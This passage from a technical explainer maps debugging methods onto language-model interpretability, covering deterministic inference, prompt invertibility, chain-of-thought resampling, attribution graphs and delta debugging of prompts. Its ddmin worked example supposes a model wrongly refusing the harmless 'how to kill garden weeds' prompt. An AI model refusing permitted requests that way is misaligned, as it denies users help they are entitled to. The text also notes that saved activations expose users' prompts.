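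### Both designs applied to a forward pass

rr can't simply record a language model running on a GPU, because it blocks direct access to the GPU, whose writes to shared memory it can't control. But both designs can still be applied to language models.

Llama 3.1 70B has 80 layers and a residual stream of 8,192 numbers. At two bytes per number, storing the stream after every layer takes 80 × 8,192 × 2 bytes, or about 1.3 megabytes, per token. A text of 10,000 tokens takes about 13 gigabytes. Hooks can make this recording, but it is not omniscient in Lewis's sense because it leaves out the attention weights and neuron activations. If each MLP has four times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions, the neuron activations alone add about 5.2 megabytes per token.

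The researcher needs only the tokens, the weights and the same arithmetic to replay a run. The 10,000 tokens take 40 kilobytes at four bytes each, about 330,000 times less than the stored streams. The weights take about 140 gigabytes, but one copy serves every run. A compromise is to save checkpoints by storing the stream after every tenth layer. This takes 1.3 gigabytes, and the researcher then never has to recompute more than nine layers to reach any state. Each checkpoint must cover all the tokens, because attention in later layers reads from earlier positions.

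A forward pass is easier to record than a program in several ways. It has a fixed number of steps, so a layer and a token position identify a moment exactly, and the recorder doesn't need to count branches. The pass also doesn't read the clock or wait for a user. The software reuses memory, but each layer only adds its output to the residual stream, so a researcher who has saved that output can subtract it to recover the previous state, apart from rounding.

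Randomness enters only between passes, when the software picks the next token, and the finished text records these choices. A researcher can therefore replay a 500-token answer in a single pass over the whole text instead of 500. The replay must also use the same arithmetic, which is harder to ensure than it sounds.

### Why the same prompt gives different answers

The order in which a computer adds a network's numbers can change the result, because it stores most of them with a limited number of significant digits and rounds after every addition. With three digits, 1000 + 4 gives 1004, which rounds to 1000, and adding another 4 gives 1000 again. Adding the two fours first gives a total of 1008, which rounds to 1010.

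In September 2025, Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* showed that differences between runs usually don't come from GPU cores finishing in an unpredictable order, as many people had thought. A GPU that repeats the same matrix multiplication 1,000 times gives exactly the same result each time, and a typical forward pass contains no operation that depends on which core finishes first.

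The cause is the batch size, the number of requests that the server processes together. To add four numbers for a single request, a GPU may have one core compute $a+b$ and another $c+d$, then add the results. With many requests, all cores are already busy, so it is faster for one core to compute the whole sum from left to right. The batch size depends on how busy the server is, which users can't see or control.

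Thinking Machines Lab gave Qwen3-235B the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero, a setting at which the software always picks the highest-scoring token. The model produced 80 different answers of 1,000 tokens each, and the most common one appeared only 78 times. All the answers were identical for the first 102 tokens. They first differed at the 103rd, where 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 gave it as "New York City".

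Rounding can change a token only when two candidates have almost the same score. This is rare, but when it happens, the model continues from a different text. *LLM-42* (Gond, Kamath and colleagues, 2026) compared the answers Llama 3.1 8B gave when the server processed prompts one at a time with its answers to the same prompts under normal load. The two answers often matched for hundreds of tokens, but after the first difference, usually almost no tokens matched at the same position.

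If the text of the failed answer is available, the researcher can feed it back into the model, so a near-tie between two tokens can't change the text of the replay. The activations will then differ from those in the original run only by rounding. This should rarely matter for reading a strong feature, but it can hide the effect of a small intervention or send a token to a different expert in a mixture-of-experts model. With only the prompt, the researcher may never see the failure again.

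### Fixing the order of addition

Thinking Machines Lab wrote *batch-invariant* kernels, which add the numbers for each request in the same order whatever the batch size. With these kernels, all 1,000 answers about Feynman were identical. In a speed test with the smaller Qwen3-8B, 1,000 requests took 26 seconds with the ordinary software, 55 with the first deterministic version and 42 after an improvement to the attention kernel.

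Inference engines soon adopted the idea. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) presents a version for SGLang, and vLLM's *batch invariance* documents an option that works on recent chips from Nvidia, AMD and Intel. Making answers exactly repeatable can slow a busy server considerably. Gond and colleagues had SGLang process 11 requests at once, only one of which needed an exactly repeatable answer. The whole batch had to use the slower kernels, and the speed fell by 56%, from 931 to 415 tokens per second.

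Their own system generates tokens with the ordinary kernels, then checks them in fixed-size groups, for which the order of addition is always the same. If a token differs, the system goes back to the last matching one and continues from there. More than half of the requests need no correction, and requests that don't need to be repeatable skip the check.

*CoRun* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) uses the ordinary kernels and keeps the batch size constant instead. It processes each prompt alone, then pads the batch with dummy requests while the model generates text. For 32 requests, one generation step took 19.4 milliseconds with the ordinary software, 88.4 with batch-invariant kernels and 32.6 with CoRun.

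The slowdown from making inference batch-invariant may soon disappear. *DeepSeek-V4* reports batch-invariant kernels for the whole model with minimal loss of speed. *Detent* (2026), from November, observes that inference engines also choose which kernels to run based on the batch, and makes that choice independent of the batch at close to normal speed.

Batch invariance does not help if the hardware changes. Splitting a model over a different number of GPUs changes the order in which they combine their partial sums. *Deterministic Inference across Tensor Parallel Sizes That Eliminates Training-Inference Mismatch* (2025) solves this by fixing the order across GPUs as well. Different types of GPU also round differently inside their matrix units. Cooper, Jeong and colleagues avoid these units in *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (2026) and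 use only operations with standardised rounding. Their matrix multiplications gave identical results on three generations of Nvidia GPUs in all seven test cases. The guarantee does not cover attention, for which they kept the existing code.

Cooper and colleagues also found a much simpler cause of differing answers. Llama 3.2's standard prompt template inserts the current date, so the prompt changed when experiments ran past midnight. This change alone caused up to 37.6% of the answers to differ between GPUs. The date is the kind of outside input that rr logs, but a researcher who saves only the user's question would miss it.

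### Logging the order of addition

Another solution is closer to rr, because it leaves the arithmetic alone and records what determines it. Cankaya (2026), in *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs*, wanted inspectors to be able to check what an AI company's computers had really computed, for example under an international agreement. Using unmodified vLLM and Hugging Face software, Cankaya found that reruns gave identical results down to the last bit if these things stayed the same:

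- the type of GPU
- the weights, in the numerical format the company used
- the way the model is split over GPUs
- the versions of all the software
- the batch size in each forward pass

Only the last of these normally changes while a server is running, and logging it takes one whole number per pass. If a pass both reads new prompts and writes answers, the log must also record which of the two each request is doing and how long each request is. The content of the other requests made no difference in any of the experiments.

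Some models with weights compressed to whole numbers, including Kimi K2 Thinking, were the exception. Their kernels let GPU cores add to the same number in whatever order they finish, so recording the settings isn't enough to reproduce the result.

Cankaya reproduced GPU results without a GPU, using a program that imitates every rounding step on an ordinary processor. For an attention block of Qwen3-4B and a text of 4,000 tokens, all 71 million intermediate numbers matched. This method would be slow for everyday debugging, but it shows that the rounding follows fixed rules. Most models can therefore be replayed exactly if the details of the run, such as the batch size and hardware, are recorded. Users of a commercial service can't do this themselves because they see neither.

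### From a state back to the prompt

If nobody recorded the input to an ordinary program, you often can't work out from its current state what came before. Sorting 11 and 14 gives the same array as sorting 14 and 11, so you can't tell from the result which order the user typed them in.

*Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues, 2025) proves that transformers almost surely preserve the prompt, even though they average and normalise vectors, which might be expected to lose information too. *Injective* means that different inputs always give different outputs, in this case different vectors at the last token. "Almost surely" means with probability one, although exceptions exist.

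For two different prompts $s$ and $s'$, let $r(s;\theta)$ be the last token's final vector in a model with parameters $\theta$. The squared distance between the two vectors is

$$g(\theta) = \lVert r(s;\theta) - r(s';\theta) \rVert^2 ,$$

and the prompts collide if it is zero. The proof has three steps:

1. All the operations in the model are *analytic*, a strong form of smoothness. An analytic function is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set of volume zero, like a curve drawn on a sheet of paper.
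2. The function $g$ is not zero everywhere, because it is possible to construct parameters for which the two prompts give different vectors. Training starts from random parameters, which have no chance of falling exactly on a set of volume zero.
3. A step of gradient descent can stretch and bend the space of parameters, but it can't squeeze a region that has volume into a set that has none. The probability of a collision therefore remains zero after any number of steps.

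A model has a finite vocabulary and a maximum text length, so there are finitely many pairs of prompts, and the result holds for all of them at once.

The assumptions exclude some real models. A neuron that replaces negative numbers with zero is not analytic, because its function has a sharp corner, and neither is a router that switches abruptly between experts. The theorem covers basic forms of gradient descent, but developers usually train language models with Adam, a more complicated method.

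Above all, the proof treats activations as real numbers with unlimited precision, but a vector of 8,192 two-byte numbers has only 131,072 bits. With a vocabulary of 128,000, each token carries about 17 bits, so there are more possible 7,800-token prompts than possible vectors, and some prompts must share a vector. Most of these prompts are gibberish, however, and collisions between texts that people actually write could still be extremely rare.

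Experiments suggest that different prompts produce different vectors. Nikolaou and colleagues compared the vectors of 100,000 prompts in six language models, about 5 billion pairs per model, and found no collisions. They then took the ten prompts with the closest vectors, added every possible next token to each, and again found no collisions among more than 343 billion pairs.

The SipIt algorithm recovers a prompt from the vectors at every position of one layer. The first vector depends only on the first token, so SipIt tries tokens from the vocabulary until one produces a matching vector. It keeps that token and repeats the search for each later position in turn. To avoid trying the whole vocabulary, it uses gradients to guess which tokens are likely to match. SipIt can still find the right token when the vectors contain small errors, as long as the errors are less than half the distance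 between the two closest candidates.

SipIt exactly recovered all 100 prompts of 20 tokens each from GPT-2 Small, in 28 seconds on average. Trying tokens in random order took more than an hour. SipIt took about 9 minutes to recover a 10-token prompt from a compressed version of Llama 3.1 8B.

This is less useful for debugging than it sounds, because anyone who has stored the vectors at every position has usually stored the text too. A prompt can in principle be recovered from the last vector alone, but Nikolaou and colleagues leave an efficient method to future work. The more practical consequence is for privacy, because a file of saved activations contains the user's text in another form.

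The theorem is also a reason to interpret a successful probe cautiously. If the last vector determines the entire prompt, a sufficiently powerful probe could compute any property of the prompt from it.

### Rewinding a text and continuing differently

A replay debugger always produces the same run, but with a language model the researcher can also return to an earlier point and get a different one. The text up to any token serves as a checkpoint, so the researcher deletes everything after that token and has the model continue with new random choices. Lewis's debugger could similarly run methods on recorded values in a separate "timeline", leaving the original recording intact.

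*Thought Anchors* (2025) uses this method to find the decisive sentences in a *chain of thought*, the reasoning that some models write before they answer. For each sentence, the researchers let the model continue 100 times and compared the final answers it reached when the sentence was kept with those it reached when a different one replaced it. In one problem, the model had to say how many binary digits the hexadecimal number 66666 has. At first it was heading for 20, four for each of the five digits. But the first 6 is 0110 in binary and the leading zero doesn't count, so the correct answer is 19. The turning point was a sentence in which the model proposed converting the number to decimal.

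*Thought Branches* (2025) gives the formula for a sentence's importance:

$$\mathrm{importance}(S_i) = D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big[\,p(A' \mid T_i \not\approx S_i)\;\big\|\;p(A)\,\big].$$

Here $p(A)$ gives the probabilities of the final answers when the model continues from the original sentence $S_i$, and $p(A' \mid T_i \not\approx S_i)$ gives the probabilities when it continues from a replacement sentence $T_i$ with a different meaning. $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how far apart two sets of probabilities are. Suppose the model is right 90% of the time with the original sentence and 30% of the time with a replacement. The importance is then $0.3\ln(0.3/0.9) + 0.7\ln(0.7/0.1) \approx 1.03$. It would be 0 if replacing the sentence made no difference.

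The replacement must differ in meaning from the deleted sentence because a model often generates a paraphrase, and including paraphrases would mix sentences with the same meaning into the comparison. To exclude them, the software compares numerical representations of the sentences' meanings and keeps the less similar half.

Even then, the deleted idea may come back a few sentences later. *Thought Branches* calls this tendency *resilience* and measures it by how many times the researchers must intervene before the idea stops returning. The paper also uses a stricter measure of importance, which counts only continuations in which the idea never reappears.

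The method takes a lot of compute, since a chain of thought with 150 sentences needs 15,000 continuations at 100 per sentence. It can also give a low score to steps that contribute to the answer. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) gives the example of a strong model that evaluates a logical expression and reaches the correct answer when it continues from any step. No single step then changes its chance of success, although the answer still depends on working through the expression. Resampling also doesn't examine the model's internals, so it can identify an important sentence but not the activations through which that sentence had its effect.

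### Too many answers to "Who set this variable?"

In `sample`, each step backwards has a single answer, and a few steps lead to the cell that the program should never have read.

In a transformer, every layer adds to nearly every number in the residual stream, and attention weights are almost never exactly zero, so each head takes a little from every earlier token it can attend to. The 13-gigabyte recording of 10,000 tokens contains 800,000 vectors, and nearly all of them had some influence on the final logits. A researcher can look up any of these vectors, but nothing in the recording marks the few that made the difference between a right and a wrong answer. When a program's history is too long to read, programmers shorten it with program slicing, which keeps only the parts of the program that affected a chosen value.

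## Program slicing: tracing an output back to what produced it

Mark Weiser introduced program slicing around 1980 and found that programmers already do something similar in their heads when they debug. The following program asks for a price and gives members a discount of 10%:

```
1  price = float(input("Price: "))
2  member = input("Member? ")
3  shop = input("Shop: ")
4  if member == "yes": price = price * 0.9
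5  print(price)
```

A *static slice* contains every statement that could affect the value in some run. To find the slice for the price on line 5, a tool works backwards. Line 1 or line 4 may have set the price, so line 5 has a *data dependency* on both. The assignment on line 4 also has a *control dependency* on the condition before it, which uses the answer from line 2. The slice contains lines 1, 2, 4 and 5. Line 3 cannot affect the price, so the programmer can ignore it.

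A *dynamic slice* contains only the statements that affected the value in one run. If the user answers "yes", the dynamic slice has the same lines as the static slice. If the user answers "no", the assignment on line 4 never runs, so the dynamic slice contains only lines 1 and 5.

A dynamic slice can leave out the defect. If a member types "Yes" with a capital letter, the program charges the full price because line 4 accepts only "yes" in lower case. The dynamic slice again contains only lines 1 and 5, because the failure is that something did not happen.

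Static slices tend to be too large. In *Isolating Cause-Effect Chains from Computer Programs*, Zeller (2002) complains that each statement soon depends on so many others that the slice is often not much smaller than the program. Pointers make this worse, because if a tool can't determine which variable a pointer refers to, it has to assume that writing through the pointer could change any of several.

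A statement in a slice may not be a cause either. If a program multiplies `x` by `y` and `x` is 0, the slice for the result includes `y`, and only an experiment can show that changing `y` would not alter the result.

### Asking "why did" and "why didn't"

The Whyline, a debugger for Java programs, uses slices to answer questions about a program's output. Ko and Myers explain in *Extracting and Answering Why and Why Not Questions about Java Program Output* that other tools require programmers to choose a line or variable first, and that in their studies the first guess was wrong almost 90% of the time.

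One Whyline example is a painting program whose colour sliders produce the wrong colours. The programmer draws a line and closes the program, and the Whyline loads a recording of the run. The programmer then clicks on the line and picks a question from a menu, such as why the line has its colour. The Whyline shows the event that painted the line, and a follow-up question leads to the code that created the colour. That code uses the green slider's value for the blue component.

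The Whyline answers a "why did" question by computing a dynamic slice one step at a time, as the programmer asks for each step. It shows events in the order they happened and skips those that only passed a value along unchanged.

A "why didn't" question concerns code that did not run. The Whyline first checks whether the code ran after all, because programmers often misread what they see on the screen. If it did not run, the Whyline looks for the reason:

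- An error made the program leave the routine early or jump over the code.
- A condition before the code had the wrong value.
- The program never reached that condition.
- Nothing called the routine that contains the code, in which case the Whyline repeats the search for each place that could have called it.

In the discount program, this search would find that the condition on line 4 was false because the user had typed "Yes".

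The programmer can also ask why a value was not a different one, such as why a text field is not red. The Whyline traces the path by which red could have reached the field, compares it with the path of the actual colour and finds where the two diverge. The menu offers red only if the code contains red as a possible value. The Whyline does not support questions such as why a number was not 6.08, because the answer could contain too many reasons to be useful.

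### The slice of a transformer

The static slice of a transformer's output is almost the whole network. The scores for the next token depend on the last layer's output vector for the last token. Through attention, that vector depends on the previous layer's output vectors for all tokens, and so on down to the embeddings. In the earlier example, with 80 layers and 10,000 tokens, only the last layer's outputs at the other 9,999 positions can't affect the scores. The slice contains the remaining 790,001 of 800,000 vectors, or 98.8%.

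Few influences in a neural network are exactly zero, so a dynamic slice is hardly smaller than a static one, although it leaves out any experts that did not run. A useful slice must therefore also leave out small influences. This requires a measure of influence and a threshold, whereas an ordinary slicing tool only checks whether a dependency exists.

Ziqi Zhang and colleagues built an early tool of this kind, NNSlicer, in 2020. It first records each neuron's average activation over the training data. For a given input, it calculates how far each neuron's activation departs from that average, then works backwards from the output and keeps the neurons and connections that contributed most to the output's departure. Zhang and colleagues used these slices, among other things, to detect images altered to fool a classifier. The slices did not show what the neurons represented.

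For language models, Tufanov, Hambardzumyan and colleagues (2024), in *LM Transparency Tool*, present an interface that displays *information-flow routes*, a method by Javier Ferrando and Elena Voita. It starts at the last token's final vector and works backwards. At each step, a vector $y$ is a sum of parts $z_j$, such as the previous content of the residual stream and what a layer added. The method gives each part the score

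$$p_j = \max\big(0,\; \lVert y\rVert_1 - \lVert y - z_j\rVert_1\big),$$

where $\lVert\cdot\rVert_1$ is the sum of the absolute values of a vector's entries. The importance of a part is its share of the total score. Suppose a layer adds (3.5, 4.5) to a stream that contains (−0.1, 1.2), which gives (3.4, 5.7). The layer's score is 9.1 − 1.3 = 7.8, and the score of the old content is 9.1 − 8.0 = 1.1. The layer therefore has an importance of 88%, and a threshold of 20% would cut off the old content.

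The tool needs only one forward pass and no additional training. Tufanov and colleagues report that it is about 100 times faster than methods that test each connection by changing it. The user can also see which heads and neurons contributed most within an important layer, and which tokens they promote. In one example, the small model OPT-125m must complete the year in which a war ended, given that it began in 1732. The tool shows that an MLP in layer 10 promotes numbers above 32.

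However, the importance score measures how much of a vector a part supplied, not whether that part carried the information that decided the answer. It is also never negative, so it can't distinguish a part that opposed the result from one that was irrelevant.

### How an attribution graph is built

Anthropic's *attribution graphs* use features as units and show both positive and negative influences. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) builds a graph in several steps for one predicted token.

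First, they replace the MLPs with a *cross-layer transcoder*, or CLT. A sparse autoencoder describes a vector, whereas a transcoder receives an MLP's input and predicts its output, so it stands in for the computation. If $x^\ell$ is the residual stream that layer $\ell$ reads, the CLT computes

$$a^{\ell} = \mathrm{JumpReLU}\big(W_{\mathrm{enc}}^{\ell}\,x^{\ell}\big), \qquad \hat{y}^{\ell} = \sum_{k=1}^{\ell} W_{\mathrm{dec}}^{k\to\ell}\,a^{k}.$$

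Here $a^\ell$ lists the strengths of the features at layer $\ell$, and $\hat{y}^\ell$ is the estimate of the MLP's output. JumpReLU sets every value below a learned threshold to zero. The CLT is trained much like a sparse autoencoder. The largest CLT for the language model Claude 3.5 Haiku has 30 million features, of which about 235 are active on an average token.

Each feature in a cross-layer transcoder (CLT) reads from one layer but can write to all later ones, which shortens the graph. In the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", separate transcoders for each layer produced a chain of seven Copenhagen features, each activating the next. The CLT reduced this chain to features in the first layer. But the real model may depend on such a chain, which the CLT's graph would then hide.

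Second, the researchers copy the attention weights and the normalisation divisors from the original run and hold them constant. Between one feature and the next, the network then only adds vectors and multiplies them by fixed matrices.

Third, they add *error nodes*, which contain the difference between each MLP's real output and the CLT's estimate. With these corrections, the replacement produces exactly the original output for this prompt.

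Fourth, they calculate the edges. The edge from a source feature $s$ to a target feature $t$ is

$$A_{s\to t} = a_s\,w_{s\to t},$$

where $a_s$ is the source's strength and $w_{s\to t}$ is the combined weight of all direct paths between the two. This extends direct attribution from layers to features. If a "Dallas" feature has strength 4 and the weight to a "Texas" feature is 0.5, the edge is 2. If the only other edges into "Texas" are 1.5 and −0.5, its value before the threshold is 3.

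Fifth, they prune the graph, which can have millions of edges even for a short prompt. They ignore the signs of the edges and rescale them so that those entering each node add up to 1. If "Dallas" then supplies 60% of the input to "Texas", and "Texas" supplies 50% of the input to the output "Austin", this path gives "Dallas" an influence of 30% on "Austin". With $A$ as the matrix of rescaled edges, the influence over paths of every length is

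$$B = A + A^2 + A^3 + \cdots = (I-A)^{-1} - I.$$

By default, the researchers keep the nodes that account for about 80% of the influence on the output. This usually leaves one node in ten and about one edge in 500. They then group features with similar roles by hand.

### From Dallas to Austin

The best-known graph is from *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* by Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025). They gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the text "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", and the model completed it with "Austin". The model could have memorised a link between Dallas and Austin, or first worked out that the state was Texas.

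The graph contains two routes from "Dallas" to "Austin". In one, "Dallas" features activate "Texas" features, and the word "capital" activates features that promote the names of capitals. Together, these features activate others that promote "Austin". The second route consists of direct edges.

This graph describes the replacement model, so Lindsey and colleagues tested it on the original model. When they suppressed the "Dallas" features, the "Texas" features weakened, but the features that promote capitals hardly changed, and the model named other state capitals. When they suppressed the features that promote capitals, it gave answers that were not capitals. They also replaced the "Texas" features with "California" features from a prompt about Oakland, and the model answered "Sacramento".

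The change to "Sacramento" is the strongest evidence, because a memorised link between Dallas and Austin can't explain it. The strengths of the other features are weaker evidence because, as Ameisen and colleagues point out, the procedure almost guarantees that changing a feature has the predicted effect on the features it directly feeds. Researchers often have to set features to negative multiples of their original strength, because setting them to zero changes too little. This suggests the graph misses other parts of the model that do the same job.

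### How much the graphs capture

Without error nodes and copied attention weights, the CLT's errors accumulate from layer to layer. In a test of this setup on an 18-layer research model, the replacement chose the same next token as the original in only half the cases. The test used tokens that the original had predicted correctly but with less than 80% confidence.

Error nodes make the output exactly right but leave part of it unexplained, because no edges lead into an error node. Ameisen and colleagues measure this in two ways. The *replacement score* is the share of influence on the output that traces back to the words of the prompt rather than to error nodes. The *completeness score* gives partial credit by measuring how much of the input to each important node does not come from error nodes. In one graph, for the word "telephone" after "Examiner interviews are available via", the replacement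 score was 0.61 and the completeness score was 0.80.

Pruning lowers completeness further, as another example shows, in which the 18-layer model completes an acronym:

| Share of influence kept | Nodes left | Completeness score |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 236 | 0.87 |
| 90% | 137 | 0.83 |
| 80% (default) | 55 | 0.70 |
| 70% | 27 | 0.58 |

Here, a graph small enough to read omits almost a third of the explanation by this measure. A programmer who asks for a slice does not have to trade completeness for readability.

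Ameisen and colleagues also switched off features one at a time on 20 prompts and compared the effects on later features with the influence shown in the graph. The rank correlation was 0.72, where 1 would mean identical rankings. In a separate test, changes to the replacement model and to the original model had similar effects one layer later, but the differences grew considerably over several layers. The graphs are therefore more reliable for short steps than for long chains.

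Lindsey and colleagues estimate that the graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Their published examples are successes, and they say even these cover only a small fraction of what the model does. A typical failure was a prompt in scrambled spelling that asked for malicious software. The model refused, but almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, so the researchers could not trace the source of the refusal. Limits of sparse dictionaries, such as feature splitting, also affect the graphs.

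When a graph works, an experienced user can often spot the main mechanism within ten minutes and understand the overall picture in one to two hours. But training the cross-layer transcoder (CLT) comes first, and Ameisen and colleagues estimate that this would take about 3,800 hours on an H100 GPU for the open model Gemma 2 9B.

Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) announced *circuit-tracer*, a library that lets outside researchers use the method. It computes graphs for models with existing transcoders and lets users change features to test them. Goodfire's *replicating circuit tracing for a simple mechanism* largely confirmed that CLTs can find interesting structure. It also found hints that different kinds of sparse replacement break the same computation into different parts. If so, a graph depends partly on the tool that produced it, whereas two correct slicing tools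 should agree about which lines of a program depend on each other.

### Explaining where the model attends

Copying the attention weights makes the edges linear, but it leaves out why the model attended to one word and not another. Ameisen and colleagues found that this omission made the graphs essentially useless for many prompts. One was "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", which Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "Sally". The graph shows only that the answer came from the earlier "Sally", which is obvious from the prompt.

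Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, added the missing part four months later. Before the softmax, an attention score is a product of the vector $x_q$ at the current token, a fixed matrix $W_{QK}$ and the vector $x_k$ at the earlier token. If sparse autoencoders describe these vectors as sums of features, $x_q = \sum_i a_i u_i$ and $x_k = \sum_j b_j v_j$, then

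$$x_q^\top W_{QK}\,x_k = \sum_i\sum_j a_i b_j\; u_i^\top W_{QK}\,v_j,$$

apart from constants and errors. Each term is the contribution of one pair of features. With 100 active features at each token there are 10,000 pairs, so the researchers look at the largest.

In the example, the relevant heads match names in general and names of aunts and uncles in particular. An earlier head had marked "Sally" as an aunt's name. When Kamath and colleagues removed this mark from what the heads could match, the model stopped repeating "Sally" and predicted common names for aunts instead.

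Kamath and colleagues also used the method to study how the model checks a statement. The model answers "Yes" when asked whether the colour of a banana is yellow, and "No" when asked whether it is red. They found that one group of heads attends to "banana" when the stated colour fits, and another group does so when it doesn't. This surprised them, because they had expected the model to recall the colour of bananas first and then compare. Changing "yellow" features to "red" in the input to these heads was enough to turn "Yes" into "No". The same heads helped the model check whether 18 + 5 = 23.

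The extended graphs use sparse autoencoders between layers in place of a CLT, so the edges that pass through MLPs are no longer linear and may hold only for the prompt being studied. A high score also doesn't guarantee a high attention weight, because tokens compete for attention. The method scores every token, but researchers still have to search by hand for the scores that explain why the model did not attend elsewhere.

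Other researchers have tried to make attention easier to read. *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025) trains GPT-2 further so that most of its attention weights have no effect. In the resulting model, about 16 times fewer token pairs and 3.4 times fewer heads account for 90% of the influence along an edge. The research group OpenMOSS replaces both attention and the MLPs with sparse units. Neuronpedia, a website for exploring such graphs, offers this for the small model Qwen3-1.7B. *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* (2026) finds the features that queries and keys match on without training a sparse autoencoder.

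The problem is not solved in general. *DifFRACT* (2026), which applies attribution graphs to an image generator, still treats attention weights as constants and leaves their explanation to future work.

### Why one word and not another

A graph for a single token can be misleading, because much of what raises that token's score also raises the scores of competing tokens. Ameisen and colleagues show this with the text "Fact: Michael Jordan plays the sport of", which their 18-layer model completes with "basketball". The word "sport" activates features that promote the names of sports in general. "Michael Jordan" activates basketball features, which raise the score of "basketball" and lower that of "football".

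To ask why the model chose "basketball" and not "football", a researcher can subtract the edges into one score from those into the other, as direct attribution does for the contributions of layers. The following numbers are invented:

| Source | Effect on "basketball" | Effect on "football" | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Features for sports in general | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| Basketball features | 3 | −2 | 5 |
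| Sum | 7 | 2 | 5 |

The general sports features contribute most to the score of "basketball", but they don't affect the choice between the two words. The difference between the two scores is also the right quantity to explain because it alone determines how much more likely one word is than the other. The softmax divides the exponential of each score by the same total, so the ratio of the probabilities is $e^{7-2}$, or about 148.

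This resembles how the Whyline compares the path of the actual colour with the path red would have taken. In both cases, the person asking must name the alternative. For a language model, the alternative must also be reduced to a particular token, which is difficult for questions such as why the model gave bad advice.

The subtraction can still miss the reason if it lies in a feature that stayed off. Claude 3.5 Haiku has features for being unable to answer a question. They are on by default, and familiar names suppress them. If the model invents a fact about a name it only vaguely recognises, the reason may be that these features were off when they should have been on. An attribution graph normally shows only active features, so it leaves out the ones that were off, just as the dynamic slice of the discount program leaves out line 4. To find such features, the researchers ran the model on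 pairs of prompts, one about Michael Jordan and one about an invented "Michael Batkin", and examined the features that were active on at least one prompt.

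## Delta debugging of inputs: shrinking a prompt to the part that matters

Delta debugging needs only an input that causes a failure and an automatic check of the output. It deletes part of the input, runs the program again and keeps the deletion if the program still fails. Repeating this leaves a much shorter input that causes the same failure, as far as the check can tell. The procedure also works on prompts, even for a model that the user can reach only through a company's website, because it doesn't need access to what happened inside the run. Slicing does need that access, since it traces an output back through the run.

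### The ddmin algorithm

Zeller and Hildebrandt (2002), in *Simplifying and Isolating Failure-Inducing Input*, call their algorithm ddmin. It relies on a *test function*, which runs the program on a candidate input and returns one of three outcomes:

- *fail*, if the run shows the failure under investigation
- *pass*, if it does not
- *unresolved*, if the result is unclear, for example because the program crashed in a different place

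The full input must fail and the empty input must pass. Starting with $n = 2$, ddmin does the following:

1. It splits the input into $n$ parts of about equal size.
2. It tests each part alone. If one fails, ddmin discards everything else and returns to step 1 with $n = 2$.
3. If no part fails, it tests each *complement*, which is the input without one of the parts. If a complement fails, ddmin continues with it and lowers $n$ by 1 (but never below 2), so that the parts stay the same size.
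4. If no complement fails either, it doubles $n$ and tries again with smaller parts. It stops when each part is a single element and it has tried removing every one.

Testing a small part alone can shrink the input a lot, but that part is unlikely to trigger the failure. Its complement, the rest of the input, is more likely to trigger the failure because it is closer to the original, but keeping it removes less.

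The result is *1-minimal*, meaning that removing any single element makes the failure disappear. A shorter failing input may still exist. Suppose a program crashes whenever it evaluates `f(x)`. The input `f((x))` is 1-minimal, because deleting any one character either breaks the brackets or removes something the crash needs. But deleting one bracket from each side leaves `f(x)`, which still crashes the program. A tester would have to try all $2^n$ subsets of an input with $n$ elements to be sure of finding the shortest failing one.

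In the worst case, ddmin needs $n^2 + 3n$ tests. If a single element causes the failure regardless of the other elements, ddmin needs at most $2\log_2 n$. For 1,000 elements, these bounds are about a million tests and 20 tests.

Zeller and Hildebrandt tried ddmin on Mozilla, the browser project behind Netscape 6. In July 1999, Mozilla had more than 370 open bug reports that nobody had simplified, and it was asking volunteers to cut them down by hand. In one report, the browser crashed when a user printed a certain page. The recorded session contained 95 user actions, which ddmin reduced to three in 82 test runs: pressing Alt and P, pressing the mouse button on "Print", and releasing it. Another 57 runs reduced the page from 896 lines of HTML to one. All 139 runs took 35 minutes on a 500 MHz PC. Shortening the remaining line character by character left only `<SELECT>`, the tag for a selection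 list.

### Eight words by hand

Suppose a model wrongly refuses to answer "Please tell me how to kill garden weeds", and that (unknown to the tester) it refuses any text that contains both "how" and "kill". The test function returns "fail" for a refusal and "pass" for an answer. Leaving out candidates it has already tested, ddmin proceeds like this:

| Test | Candidate | Result | Next step |
|---|---|---|---|
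| 1–2 | "Please tell me how", "to kill garden weeds" | Both answered | Split into four parts |
| 3–6 | "Please tell", "me how", "to kill", "garden weeds" | All answered | Try complements |
| 7 | "me how to kill garden weeds" | Refused | Drop "Please tell" |
| 8 | "me how garden weeds" | Answered | Put "to kill" back |
| 9 | "me how to kill" | Refused | Drop "garden weeds" |
| 10–13 | "me", "how", "to", "kill" | All answered | Try complements |
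| 14 | "how to kill" | Refused | Drop "me" |
| 15 | "how kill" | Refused | Drop "to" and stop |

The search takes 15 tests, compared with a worst case of 88 for eight words. If "kill" alone had triggered the refusal, five would have been enough.

### Early results on language and code models

The first results on learned models were strange. Feng, Wallace and colleagues (2018), in *Pathologies of Neural Models Make Interpretations Difficult*, used a simpler method than ddmin, called input reduction. It repeatedly removes the word that matters least to the model's confidence in its answer, and stops before the answer changes. The importance of word $x_i$ in a text $x$ is

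$$g(x_i \mid x) = f(y \mid x) - f(y \mid x_{-i}),$$

where $f(y \mid x)$ is the probability of the model's original answer $y$ and $x_{-i}$ is the text without that word. To save time, the researchers estimated this difference from gradients. They also explored several orders of deletion to find the shortest remnants.

One model read a paragraph about Nikola Tesla and correctly answered the question "What did Tesla spend Astor's money on?" It gave the same answer when the question was cut to "did", and its confidence rose from 0.78 to 0.91. Shortened questions about a paragraph or an image averaged 2.3 words, and shortened sentences that a model had to compare with another sentence averaged 1.5.

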